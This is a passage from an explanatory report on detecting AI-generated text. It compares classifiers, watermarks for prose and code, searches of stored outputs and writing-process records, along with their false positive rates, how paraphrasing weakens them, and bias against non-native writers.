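It is harder to say what commercial detectors recognise, because the companies keep their models private. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that Pangram is a trained neural classifier that doesn't use perplexity, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies across a text. That difference may explain why rewriting hurt GPTZero more than Pangram in Jabarian and Imas's tests. *DACTYL* (2025) reports that Pangram's developers also look for texts that confuse their detector and retrain it on them. In the paper's own tests, Pangram clearly outperformed the other ready-made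 detectors.

All these experiments used software to reword the text, and none tested essays that a student had rewritten by hand, sentence by sentence. Such essays should be harder to detect from patterns typical of language models, because the new phrases come from a person. The expert readers might still notice the essay's structure or its generic examples, but these studies didn't test that.

### Variation without rewording

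Asking a model to write in a particular style can also make its text harder to detect. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words from three leading models. The detectors missed at most 1% of the passages written from a short, plain request, but when the models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%.

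The detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitations in scientific writing, but no more than 5% in fiction. Each rate comes from 99 passages and is therefore uncertain, but all three detectors had the most trouble with scientific writing. One likely reason is that scientific conventions leave less room for a person or a model to write distinctively.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* argues that most robustness research overlooks this kind of variation because it treats evasion as happening after a text is written. A template or length requirement also changes how a text reads, even when nobody is trying to deceive a detector.

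### How classifiers compare with watermarks

An industry paper at ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology, compared six watermarks with two classifiers and found no overall winner. The classifiers did better on short texts, and the watermarks held up better when individual words changed.

A classifier can use a single characteristic phrase, which may explain its advantage on short texts. It may do worse when individual words are changed, because a few odd substitutions can make a whole passage look less predictable. An institution with access to both a classifier and a watermark detector could use one to compensate for the other's weaknesses, but it would also have to deal with the false positives of both.

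### Who gets falsely accused

In 2023, researchers at Stanford ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. Gizmodo reported that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-generated on average, but cleared more than 90% of essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same fifth or so of the TOEFL essays, so checking with another of the seven would not have helped those writers.

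The researchers suspected that perplexity was the cause, since people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more common words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the eighth-graders' essays after ChatGPT simplified theirs.

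Students were already facing such accusations. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes how Turnitin's detector flagged most of a student's paper as AI-generated, even though the instructor, Taylor Hahn, had worked with the student on its outline and drafts. Over the semester, Hahn noticed that the tool flagged international students much more often.

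Later studies suggest that the bias depends on the detector and the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native speakers. The non-native speakers' writing was no more predictable than that of native speakers, and current detectors worked without relying on perplexity. The study is good evidence that the bias isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that detectors are fair to non-native writers of English.

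*Style as a Confound* reports the false positive rates of 13 open detectors on English academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. Four detectors based on simple token statistics flagged nearly every manuscript. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, RADAR 88% and Binoculars almost none. The study used each detector as supplied, so stricter thresholds would lower some of these rates but miss more AI text.

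Binoculars' result shows that a detector based on predictability can avoid wrongly flagging non-native writers' text if it corrects for the model's own predictions. But Binoculars was also among the detectors that rewording weakened most. In these studies, paraphrasing barely changed RADAR's ranking of short texts, but RADAR flagged most human manuscripts at its default setting.

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* looked at scholarly writing, including human drafts improved with AI. According to i-HLS, a technology news site, the study found that the most accurate tools were also the most biased against non-native authors.

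The best commercial detectors now have much lower false positive rates than those of 2023. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one, a rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval up to 0.11%). At 0.11%, a school would expect about one false accusation among the 900 honest essays in the earlier example. But a rate measured on published abstracts may not hold for students' essays. Epoch AI found that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 1% of blog posts and scientific passages, but 10% of fiction.

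### How quickly a detector ages

Nakajima and Mizuno also provide the most direct evidence on how detectors age. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS. They then trained detectors on different selections of these rewrites and set each detector to a 1% false positive rate.

A detector trained on the model version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. When trained only on earlier versions from the same company, it still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The exceptions were GPT-5, where it caught 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family, where it caught 3.8%.

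Detectors become outdated at uneven rates as new models appear. A detector trained only on the oldest Alibaba model, Qwen2.5, still caught 86% of rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8, while one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model. Detectors generally did worse on another model the more its word frequencies differed from those of the model they were trained on (a rank correlation of −0.85).

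*LLMTrace* (2025) also found no sign that being newer makes a model harder to detect. One of its detectors did better on recent models, probably because its training data contained more text like theirs. A detector's age seems to matter less than whether its training data includes text from models that write like the one being tested.

Pangram had the same difficulty as the researchers' own detectors. The version that flagged only one of the 5,000 human abstracts missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A very low false positive rate doesn't rule out this problem, because it is measured on human writing, which doesn't change when a company releases a new model.

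The texts were AI rewrites of human abstracts, so the collapse might be smaller for text that a model wrote from scratch. But the researchers' detectors had an advantage, because they were trained on the same kind of scientific writing they were tested on.

### Is retraining like updating virus signatures?

When a new model appears, developers collect its output and send customers an updated detector, much as antivirus companies respond to new malware. Nakajima and Mizuno's results confirm that detectors need this maintenance, as the history of malware suggested. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular public audits, comparable to stress tests for banks.

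Unlike a virus signature, a trained detector often recognises a new model's output without an update. Most of the detectors trained only on output from past model versions did so.

But adding a new model to a detector makes it flag more human text, a problem that adding a signature mostly avoids. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 detectors, one for each model version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, including Muse-Glimmer's, but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, that rate would have been about 21% (1 − 0.99²³), but many detectors flagged the same human texts.

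They then trained one detector on examples from all 23 versions. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some Muse-Glimmer rewrites. The 23 separate detectors worked better when their thresholds were tightened to produce about as few false alarms as the single detector, but they still missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

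Detectors need training data from old models as well as new ones, because people may still be using the old ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

Human writing also changes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) applied one detection method to human-written abstracts from before ChatGPT. The method estimated that AI had written 2.3% of the sentences in abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020, though the correct figure for both years was zero. Methods that adapted to the incoming texts were less affected.

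Developers can correct for this drift only if they have recent writing they know a human wrote, and an essay from 2026 rarely comes with proof that no AI helped write it.

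## Is AI-written code harder to trace than prose?

In most published tests, code is harder to trace than prose. A programming language allows few ways to write a given instruction, so a model makes fewer choices that could carry a watermark, and a person solving the same problem often writes much the same code. Most of the remaining choices concern names, comments and layout, which programmers routinely change.

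### The free choices in a three-line function

Suppose a student on a programming course asks a chatbot for a Python function that averages a list of marks:

```python
def average(marks):
    total = sum(marks)
    return total / len(marks)
```

Python's grammar fixes the word `def`, the brackets, the colon and the indentation. The need for a correct answer fixes more of the code, such as the number the function divides by. The model was free to choose the names `average`, `marks` and `total`, but only once each. After writing `marks` in the first line, it had to use the same name in the second and third.

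The model could also have added a comment or done the calculation in one line:

```python
def mean_score(scores):
    # Add up the scores, then divide by how many there are
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The two functions give the same result for any list of marks. A student who had never used a chatbot could have written either, character for character, so nothing in the code would show where it came from.

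Ordinary editing leaves most of an essay's words in place. Routine work on a program often changes the parts that could have been written differently without affecting what the program does, even when no one is trying to hide where the code came from. Many teams run a formatter, a tool that imposes one standard layout on everyone's code. Programmers also rename variables to match the rest of a project, delete outdated comments, and refactor, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

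### What the AI companies say about code

Anthropic says code "has generally less watermarking than some other forms of text", because it often has to be exact. Anthropic doesn't apply the watermark where the code needs one particular term to work. The watermark can still appear where the choice is arbitrary, and Anthropic gives comments as an example. Output from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is covered, so a long, heavily commented program may contain enough of the watermark to detect. But comments are also the easiest part of a program to delete, because the program runs the same without them.

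OpenAI's textGrain also covers code, according to the Engadget article *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026). OpenAI's detector did much worse on mathematics than on psychology, and code is probably more like mathematics, since both leave little choice of symbols. Dao and colleagues also found that the open version of Google's SynthID-Text produced excess false positives on Python code.

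In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) single out coding as a task where a model's next-token predictions are nearly deterministic. They look for the most effective way to use a watermark's random numbers in such text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee say textGrain builds on this work, but their analysis shows how quickly textGrain's signal still fades as a model becomes more certain.

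Δ measures uncertainty as the probability that the model picks any token other than its most likely one. When Δ is small and the entropy budget is large, the average signal per token shrinks in proportion to Δ in textGrain and in proportion to the entropy in Aaronson's scheme. Suppose a model has one plausible alternative at each position, and the chance of picking it falls from 10% in loose prose to 1% in code. The entropy falls by a factor of about six, and Δ by a factor of ten. Since the length needed for detection is inversely proportional to the square of the signal per token, textGrain would need roughly 100 times as many tokens. These proportions hold only approximately at these values, but they suggest why a watermark that works on a page of prose can be undetectable in a page of code.

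### Watermarking only the free choices

The green-list watermark causes two problems in code. If the nudge towards green tokens is weak, the model writes the required tokens regardless of their colour, and the checker finds little sign of the watermark. If the nudge is strong, the model may write a green token where only a red one would work. In a real case from *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023), the model should have written "sum" after "return", but it wrote "mean" because "sum" was on the red list and "mean" was on the green list, and the program failed.

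Their solution, SWEET (Selective WatErmarking via Entropy Thresholding), leaves such positions alone. Before each token, the software calculates the entropy of the model's predictions and applies the green list only if it exceeds a set threshold. The checker recalculates the entropies, discards every token below the threshold and computes z from the rest:

z = (G′ − γT′) / √(T′γ(1 − γ))

This is the earlier formula, except that T′ counts only the high-entropy tokens and G′ only the green ones among them.

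In an invented function of 60 tokens, with γ = 0.25, 40 tokens are fixed, and 10 of these are green by chance. The other 20 are free, and the watermark makes 14 of them green. A checker that counts every token finds 24 green ones, against 15 expected by chance, which gives a z of 2.7. A checker that counts only the free tokens finds 14, against 5 expected, which gives a z of 4.6 and passes the usual threshold of 4. Both counts are nine above chance, but the second is subject to less random variation. Lee and colleagues prove that discarding low-entropy tokens raises the guaranteed minimum of z, provided the entropy threshold doesn't exclude too many. In their experiments, detection improved as they raised this threshold, then declined once too few tokens carried the watermark.

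The researchers tested SWEET with StarCoder, an open model for programming, on three sets of Python problems that come with tests to show whether a program works. The table compares SWEET with the ordinary green list when each was allowed to reduce the number of working programs by about a tenth. Detection rates are for a false positive rate below 5%.

| Problem set | Working programs, no watermark | Green list: working | Green list: detected | SWEET: working | SWEET: detected |
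|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

SWEET did much better, but it still missed more than half of the unedited data-science programs. The 5% limit is also loose, and the usual 1% limit would lower all the detection rates.

The share of working programs lost to strong detection varied just as widely. To reach an AUC of at least 0.9, the ordinary green list broke 24% of the working programs on HumanEval and 67% on DS-1000. Few companies would sell a programming assistant that broke even a quarter of its working programs. SWEET broke 2% on HumanEval and 29% on DS-1000.

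Commercial providers prefer watermarks that preserve the model's odds of choosing each word, which avoids this problem but leaves less to detect. Lee and colleagues tested one such scheme, EXP-EDIT, on HumanEval, and detection was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.49. When they made the model's word choices more random, the AUC rose to 0.73, but the share of working programs fell from about 33% to 19%. The randomness caused this drop, since only 18% of unwatermarked programs generated with the same randomness worked. EXP-EDIT is older than Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes, so its results don't carry over directly to theirs.

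SWEET is also awkward to use because the checker needs the original model and the request that produced the code to recalculate the entropies exactly, and a teacher has neither. When Lee and colleagues used a few generic requests instead, detection was worse, but still better than with the ordinary green list. In another test, they replaced the 13-billion-parameter model that had written the code with a 7-billion-parameter one, and detection was only slightly worse. They suggest this worked because the two models had learned from the same training data.

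Code is harder to trace partly because it is often short. Human solutions to the three sets of problems average 57 tokens, far below the EU code's 200-token minimum for watermarking. On ClassEval, where the model writes a whole class (a group of related functions), SWEET detected 92% of the programs and the ordinary green list detected 84%. Large pieces of code may therefore be traceable even when single functions are not.

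StarCoder also solved only about a third of the problems. Today's models program far better and probably assign a higher probability to each token they pick, so SWEET's percentages are probably too optimistic for a current model writing short functions. This fits Fernandez and colleagues' results with their largest model.

### Changing a program without changing what it does

Code is harder to reword than prose because one wrong change can stop a program from working, which rules out many substitutions that would be harmless in an essay. But the result is easier to check, because a programmer can run tests to see whether the new version still works, and essays have no equivalent test.

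Lee and colleagues measured watermark detection on 273 MBPP programs as they renamed more and more of the variables. Every watermark became harder to detect. SWEET remained the best, but its AUC fell to about 0.8 once all the variables were renamed, because names make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens in code. SWEET concentrates its watermark in these tokens, where the model has a choice and where programmers most often make changes.

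Suppose 10 of the 20 free tokens in the invented 60-token function belong to names, and a colleague renames everything. The other 10 still contain about 7 green tokens, and the new names add 2 or 3 by chance. The checker then finds 9 or 10 green tokens, compared with the 5 expected by chance, and z drops from 4.6 to about 2.3. The actual drop would be larger because each new name also changes the green list for the token after it.

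*Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024) tested a wider range of changes. Its software went through the structure of watermarked Python programs, making random changes that preserved their function. Even minor changes greatly reduced detection, and the true positive rate fell below 50% in many cases. The programs came from several models, so the weakness isn't limited to one.

These results are for research watermarks on code from 2023 and 2024 models. Random changes also differ from a programmer's edits, which might alter more or less of a function. Still, the changes are similar enough to everyday refactoring to suggest that light editing may remove the watermark from a short function. That undermines a distinction that is useful for prose, between light editing, which a watermark might survive, and a determined effort to remove it.

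### Classifiers that read code

Predictability is a poor way to distinguish machine-written code from human-written code, because people writing code often have to use the expected token too. Lee and colleagues ran several detectors designed for prose on StarCoder's Python functions. Nearly all the AUCs were between 0.43 and 0.57, and the best was 0.61. On the MBPP problems, GPTZero's AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

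Machine-written code was again easier to detect when it was longer. On ClassEval, GPTZero's AUC rose to 0.89, and it caught 80% of the machine-written classes at a false positive rate below 5%. A detector based only on the probability of the code reached 0.85, but OpenAI's old classifier stayed at 0.50. These tools date from 2023, so their failure on short functions doesn't show that a detector trained on code would fail.

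SemEval-2026 Task 13 was a competition in which research teams tried their detectors on the same data. The organisers supplied 500,000 training samples, about 457,000 in Python and the rest in C++ and Java, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), one team's account of its entry. These samples were short solutions to algorithmic problems. The test added five other languages (Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript) and code from research and from production software.

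Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained their detector to give consistent answers when the names in a program were hidden, so that it would rely less on vocabulary. That should help against renaming. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human code and machine code, was 0.993 on validation data and 0.845 on the test set, which included unfamiliar languages and domains.

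If the detector misclassified human-written and AI-written code at the same rate, a score of 0.845 would mean that it got about 15% of each wrong. In a class of 1,000 students, 100 of whom had handed in AI-written programs, it would catch about 85 of them and wrongly flag about 140 of the other 900. With a score of 0.993, it would wrongly flag only six or seven. A school that relied on the higher validation score could badly underestimate how many honest students it would accuse, even if nobody had disguised any code.

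The new languages may not be the only cause of the drop, because the kind of software changed too. The drop is consistent with Nakajima and Mizuno's results on prose from unfamiliar models, and code can be unfamiliar in more ways than prose because the same model can write in dozens of programming languages.

Identifying which model wrote a piece of code is harder still. Another part of the competition tested this with 10 model families. Human code made up 88.4% of the data, and the most common category was 221 times as large as the rarest. With standard training, Chauhan and Nur's detector was right 88.4% of the time, but its macro F1 was only 0.086. A detector that labelled every program as human would be right just as often and score about 0.085, so theirs had learned almost nothing about telling the models apart. Chauhan and Nur blame the imbalance, and a more even training set might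 give a better result. But imbalance is also normal outside competitions, where a checker may have plenty of human code and few confirmed examples from a new model.

A third part of the competition covered code that people and AI had written together, and code altered to hide its origin. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes adapting a detector of machine-written prose by rebuilding it on models better suited to code. The resulting systems were competitive in all three parts but well behind the best teams. Methods for detecting AI-written prose therefore carry over to code to some extent when they are built on such models.

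Joint authorship may be a bigger obstacle to detection in practice than deliberate rewording. A programmer often accepts a few suggested lines, changes one and writes the next by hand, so a single function can contain both human and machine-written lines. A detector that must label the whole function "human" or "AI" cannot label it correctly.

### What a program does and who wrote it

A reworked AI-written program, like self-changing malware, must still do the same job, so its behavior seems a natural place to look for evidence of its origin.

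This doesn't work because an assignment on a programming course specifies what the program must do, so all the correct answers behave alike, whoever wrote them. Given the marks 50, 60 and 70, both averaging functions return 60, and a third version written by the teacher would too.

Programs written for the same assignment behave differently only where the assignment leaves the behaviour open. Both functions fail if the list of marks is empty, whereas a more cautious programmer might have returned zero or displayed a message. If two students' programs have several odd faults in common, a teacher has some reason to suspect a shared source, but that source might be a chatbot, a textbook or one of the students. A single common oversight, such as forgetting the empty list, doesn't justify that suspicion.

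Software companies have sometimes put evidence of origin into programs to fight piracy. Lee and colleagues distinguish static marks, which replace or reorder parts of the code, from dynamic marks, which are added when the program is compiled or run. They warn that one recent static method, which swaps pieces of code for equivalents, depends on rules specific to each programming language, and that someone who knew the rules could reverse it. Dynamic marks show that running a program can reveal its origin if someone has deliberately added a mark.

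A malware scanner doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI wrote a program, because its job is to stop harmful actions. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence researchers reported experimental malware that called a language model to rewrite its own code, much as older metamorphic viruses rewrote theirs. Defenders can still catch such a program when it steals files or contacts the model.

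## Do signals in meaning, stored records or writing behaviour last longer than signals in wording?

Antivirus companies detected disguised code by watching what it did when it ran. An essay doesn't run, so a detector that looks past wording has to use the meaning of the sentences, a copy the provider kept, or a record of how the person produced the text. A watermark in the meaning survives only if the reworded sentences keep roughly the same meaning. A search of stored outputs works if the reworded passage resembles its original more than human writing usually resembles anything in the collection. A record of the writing process doesn't depend on the final text, but the person has to write where the process is being recorded.

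### Marking sentences instead of words

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, describe an early semantic watermark. It relies on a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (768 in this case). The numbers work like coordinates, and the encoder gives sentences with similar meanings nearby positions. SemStamp uses those positions much as the green list uses words:

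1. The software cuts the space of meanings with three random planes. Every sentence lies on one side or the other of each plane, which makes eight regions.
2. The region of the previous sentence determines which two of the eight regions are valid for the next sentence.
3. The model writes a whole candidate sentence. The software keeps it if it falls in a valid region and not too close to a plane, and otherwise has the model try again, up to a set limit.
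4. To test a text, the checker counts the sentences in valid regions and calculates z as for the green list, with sentences in place of tokens.

Suppose a student changes "Rigid alliances turned a regional crisis into a world war" to "Because the alliances were so inflexible, a local dispute grew into a global conflict". Few of the original words remain, but the new sentence should still fall in the same region. The gap around each plane helps by excluding borderline sentences, which a small shift in meaning could push across. Hou and colleagues also trained the encoder on pairs of paraphrases so that it would place the two sentences in each pair close together.

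The tests used 200-token passages and a false positive rate of 1%. Before rewording, SemStamp and the green list each detected about 94% or more. After a general-purpose language model paraphrased the passages sentence by sentence, SemStamp detected 34% of news passages, 55% of book summaries and 48% of Reddit posts, while the green list detected 17%, 17% and 27%. Marking the meaning roughly doubled or tripled detection, but SemStamp still missed about half the texts.

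One reason is that a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. In a ten-sentence passage, an average of 2.5 sentences would fall in valid regions by chance. If all ten are valid, z is 5.5, but if rewording leaves only six valid, z drops to 2.6. A 30-sentence essay with the same 60% valid would still have a z of 4.4. Semantic watermarks, like token watermarks, need length, though SemStamp did better than the green list at every length Hou and colleagues tried, from 100 to 400 tokens.

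The main drawback is speed. The model wrote an average of 13.8 sentences for each one the software kept, and generation took 20.9 times as long as without a watermark. A provider could generate the candidates in parallel, but would need more memory. The watermark barely affected the quality of the writing, which had a perplexity of 10.2, compared with 10.0 for unwatermarked text and 12.2 for text with the green list.

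A follow-up, *k-SemStamp* (2024), replaces the random planes with clusters of meaning learned from a particular kind of text. This made the watermark more robust, but less so when the encoder had learned from a different kind of text, which is a drawback for chatbots that write about many subjects.

### Merged, split and reordered sentences

SemStamp ties each sentence to the one before it, so if someone splits a sentence in two, the checker tests the second half and the untouched sentence after it against what may be the wrong regions. Merging two sentences has a similar effect. Hou and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't withstand reordering either.

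Ordinary paraphrasing often makes such changes. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase 500 web texts, and most of the results had a different number of sentences from the original. When they had it paraphrase whole book summaries, SemStamp's detection rate fell from 91% to 22%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Deleting a random fifth of the sentences and leaving the rest intact reduced the detection rate to about 50%.

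AliMark, their alternative, bases a sentence's mark on its position in the text instead of on the previous sentence. A secret sequence of ones and zeros assigns eight digits to each position. The software computes eight digits for a sentence by comparing its coordinates with eight secret directions. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software chooses one whose digits best match those assigned to its position.

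The checker then tries to undo the paraphrasing by making new versions of the text, each with either one pair of neighbouring sentences joined or one sentence cut in half. A 30-sentence essay gives 60 versions, including the unchanged one. The checker lines up each version's digits with the secret sequence, allowing for missing or extra sentences, much as a spelling checker matches a word that has lost a letter. The best match becomes the text's score. This takes about a third of a second for a text of 128 sentences.

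AliMark caught 67% of the paraphrased book summaries at the 5% false positive rate and 60% at 1%. On web text, it caught 52% and 36% at the same rates. Its checker can undo only one split or merge at a time, so a paraphrase with several of them still hides part of the watermark. Using eight candidates per sentence instead of 64 also reduced detection of the paraphrased book summaries from 67% to 30%.

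In the same test, the green list caught none of the paraphrased summaries and SynthID-Text caught 1%. Those figures probably exaggerate the weakness of token watermarks. With a milder paraphrasing model, Li and colleagues report that the green list caught 1% of book summaries at a 1% false positive rate. Hou and colleagues reported that it caught 90% with the same paraphrasing model, the same collection and a version of the same small language model. The settings must have differed in some important way, so AliMark's lead over other semantic watermarks is more reliable than its lead over token watermarks.

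### A mark that ignores order

Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMARK*, went further with a watermark, SAMark, that does not depend on a sentence's position. It uses two secret directions to divide the space of meanings into four parts. For each answer, the software picks one part at random and tries to keep every sentence inside it. The model writes 64 candidates per sentence, and among those in the chosen part, the software favours the ones far from that part's edges, because a paraphrase is less likely to move them out.

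The checker is given the two directions but not which part the software picked. It finds which way most of the sentences lean along each direction, then measures how strongly they lean together. Shuffling the sentences does not change the result.

Huo and colleagues compared SAMark with older watermarks on book summaries from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. A newer language model then thoroughly paraphrased whole passages or translated them into another language and back. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

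| Watermark | Unedited | Thorough paraphrase | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMark | 98% | 88% | 87% |
| SemStamp | 96% | 40% | 59% |
| Green list | 100% | 34% | 54% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 10% | 13% |

On web text, SAMark caught 77% after thorough paraphrasing, the green list 29%, SynthID-Text 25% and SemStamp 17%. SemStamp did worse than the two token watermarks, the green list and SynthID-Text, so moving a watermark from words to meanings is not enough by itself to make it survive paraphrasing. Detection also depends on whether the checker needs the sentences in their original order.

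These are the best results for paraphrased text from any watermark discussed so far, but they come from SAMark's developers. They did not compare it with AliMark, although two researchers worked on both. The false positive rate could also be higher for human essays on a single subject, because their sentences have related meanings and might lean in one direction too. A provider would have to check the rate on such essays before trusting the threshold.

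SAMark's costs explain why no major provider uses anything like it. The model generates about 47 tokens for each token that the reader sees. Each sentence took 4.6 seconds, compared with 0.9 for the green list, so a 30-sentence essay would take over two minutes instead of about 27 seconds. (The comparison is rough, because the two watermarks ran on different software.)

SAMark's effect on quality is unclear. Keeping every sentence in one part of the space makes a model more likely to repeat itself. Without safeguards, 29% of four-word sequences in the output were repeats, and filters against repetition reduced this to 5%. A language model that compared web texts in pairs preferred SAMark's version 82% of the time and the unwatermarked one 5% of the time. But when the same model ranked the output of all the methods together, it ranked SAMark below unwatermarked text in three of four settings.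 Huo and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't reduce quality, but these results conflict too much to support that.

### Searching what the provider stored

A provider that keeps a copy of everything its model writes doesn't need a watermark to recognise that text later. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, after measuring how much paraphrasing weakened the detectors of the time. They collected 300-token passages from three language models and reworded each passage once, using a model built for the study. This is the experiment in which DetectGPT's detection rate fell to 4.6%, on passages from GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the three models. On the same passages, the green list held up best, but its detection rate still fell from 100% to 57.2%. Both results are for the heaviest rewording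 and a 1% false positive rate. Three English teachers and editors compared 60 of the milder paraphrases with the originals, and more than 80% of their ratings were "approximately equivalent" or "nearly equivalent" in meaning.

To check a text against stored outputs, the provider compares it with each one and takes the highest similarity as the text's score. A paraphrase scores lower than an exact copy, which always gets the maximum, so the provider has to set a threshold low enough to catch paraphrases but high enough to avoid flagging human writing that happens to resemble a stored output.

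Krishna and colleagues tested whether searching stored model outputs for the original could detect paraphrased text. They used two collections of 15 million model-generated passages each, one in the style of books and the other in the style of Wikipedia articles, and paraphrased 2,000 passages. At a 1% false positive rate, the search detected 97.3% of the book paraphrases and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones. It needed passages of about 50 tokens to work well, and at 20 tokens it detected fewer than a quarter.

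The most successful search looked for shared words and gave rare ones more weight. The researchers also tried a search based on a sentence encoder, which compares meanings. In one test, three models had answered the same questions, and each search had to find heavily paraphrased answers among 9,000 stored ones. For GPT-2 XL's answers, the word-based search found 95.2% and the encoder found 75.4%. A paraphrase usually keeps names, dates and technical terms, and a rare combination of them can identify a passage even when the rest of the wording has changed. The graduate students who tried to remove a watermark by hand left similar traces.

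Repeated paraphrasing weakens even this kind of search. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the search's detection accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that the cause is uncertain, because the text may have lost its original meaning by then.

### Why providers don't offer this search

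The collections were large for a university experiment but tiny by commercial standards. Krishna and colleagues noted that ChatGPT was getting about two billion visits a month in 2023. They estimated that its monthly output would fill five terabytes, about the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that searching a month of it would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Storage and computing power are therefore minor obstacles.

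Accuracy is a bigger problem. When the Wikipedia collection grew from one million passages to 15 million, detection fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. If each further fifteenfold increase lowered detection by the same 9.6 points, it would be about 61% with 3.4 billion passages, which is less than two months of ChatGPT's output at 2023 levels. This extrapolation is crude, and detection fell by only one point for the book collection. As Krishna and colleagues suggest, a teacher could limit the search to the weeks between setting an essay and collecting it, which would shrink the collection considerably.

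The privacy problem is harder to solve technically. Each answer from such a service reveals something about other people's conversations, because anyone who suspects that a colleague asked a chatbot to draft a resignation letter could check by submitting a guess at the letter. Krishna and colleagues propose restricting access to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of searches and answering only yes or no. They also argue that detection could justify refusing a European user's request to delete data, at least temporarily. That is a questionable reason to keep every conversation, since most have nothing to do with cheating.

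A provider can search only its own records, so a school would have to ask each provider separately, as it does with watermark detectors. Nobody holds a central record of what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers. Providers could build a shared index, but it would put all their users' conversations in one place, and its size would make coincidental matches more common.

A match can also be misleading. If a chatbot recites the Gettysburg Address, the search will attribute Lincoln's speech to the chatbot unless the provider also checks the model's training data. A more common problem would be a student who writes an essay alone and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling. The corrected essay then enters the collection and matches the submitted version almost perfectly, although a watermark would be faint or absent. The full conversation would show that the student wrote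 the first version, but someone at the company would have to be willing to read it.

Companies keep logs, mainly for purposes other than detection. Krishna and colleagues report that in 2023 OpenAI stored conversations for at least 30 days to monitor abuse, even for users who had opted out of keeping a history. A log kept for only 30 days would not help identify an essay that a student generated in September and handed in at the end of term. The text detectors that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer test for watermarks and don't search past conversations.

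### Recording how someone wrote

A drafting record captures text as it is entered, so there is no need to search for a source. In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare their writing platform of the same name with seven products, including Turnitin Clarity, Grammarly Authorship and GPTZero's writing reports. All eight can replay how a document developed, and most also log what the writer copied and pasted. Humanly records 27 kinds of activity, including when the writer uses its built-in AI assistant or leaves the page.

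Such a record can separate cases that look alike in the final text. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of essays that students wrote with access to ChatGPT, includes replays of the whole writing process. One student had ChatGPT produce the first draft and made only minimal edits to match their own style. Another used it to help with grammar, spelling and vocabulary. A classifier might give both essays the same score, but a teacher who watched the replays could easily tell them apart.

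A stored record of how text was written can reveal AI use that a classifier misses when it analyses only the finished text. In one informal check in June 2026, Zhu and colleagues generated text with the assistant in GPTZero's browser extension. The extension recorded this, but GPTZero's separate scan rated the text human.

Rewording can't weaken this evidence, because the record includes the rewording. But the record covers only what happens inside the document. Zhu and colleagues say their certificate can't rule out outside help, since a writer may type in text from elsewhere. A replay of careful typing looks much the same whether the student composed the sentences or copied them from a phone.

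### Telling composing from copying

Researchers have therefore looked at typing rhythm. An early study, *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), trained classifiers on pauses, rhythm and corrections to separate honest from AI-assisted writing. The idea is that people pause before difficult passages when they compose as they type, but type at a steadier pace when they copy.

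*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) examines the correlation between how complex each part of a text is and how long the writer paused before it. In published data, this correlation is between 0.35 and 0.55 for people composing and below 0.15 for people copying. These figures come mostly from different datasets with different participants, so some of the gap may have causes other than the difference between composing and copying.

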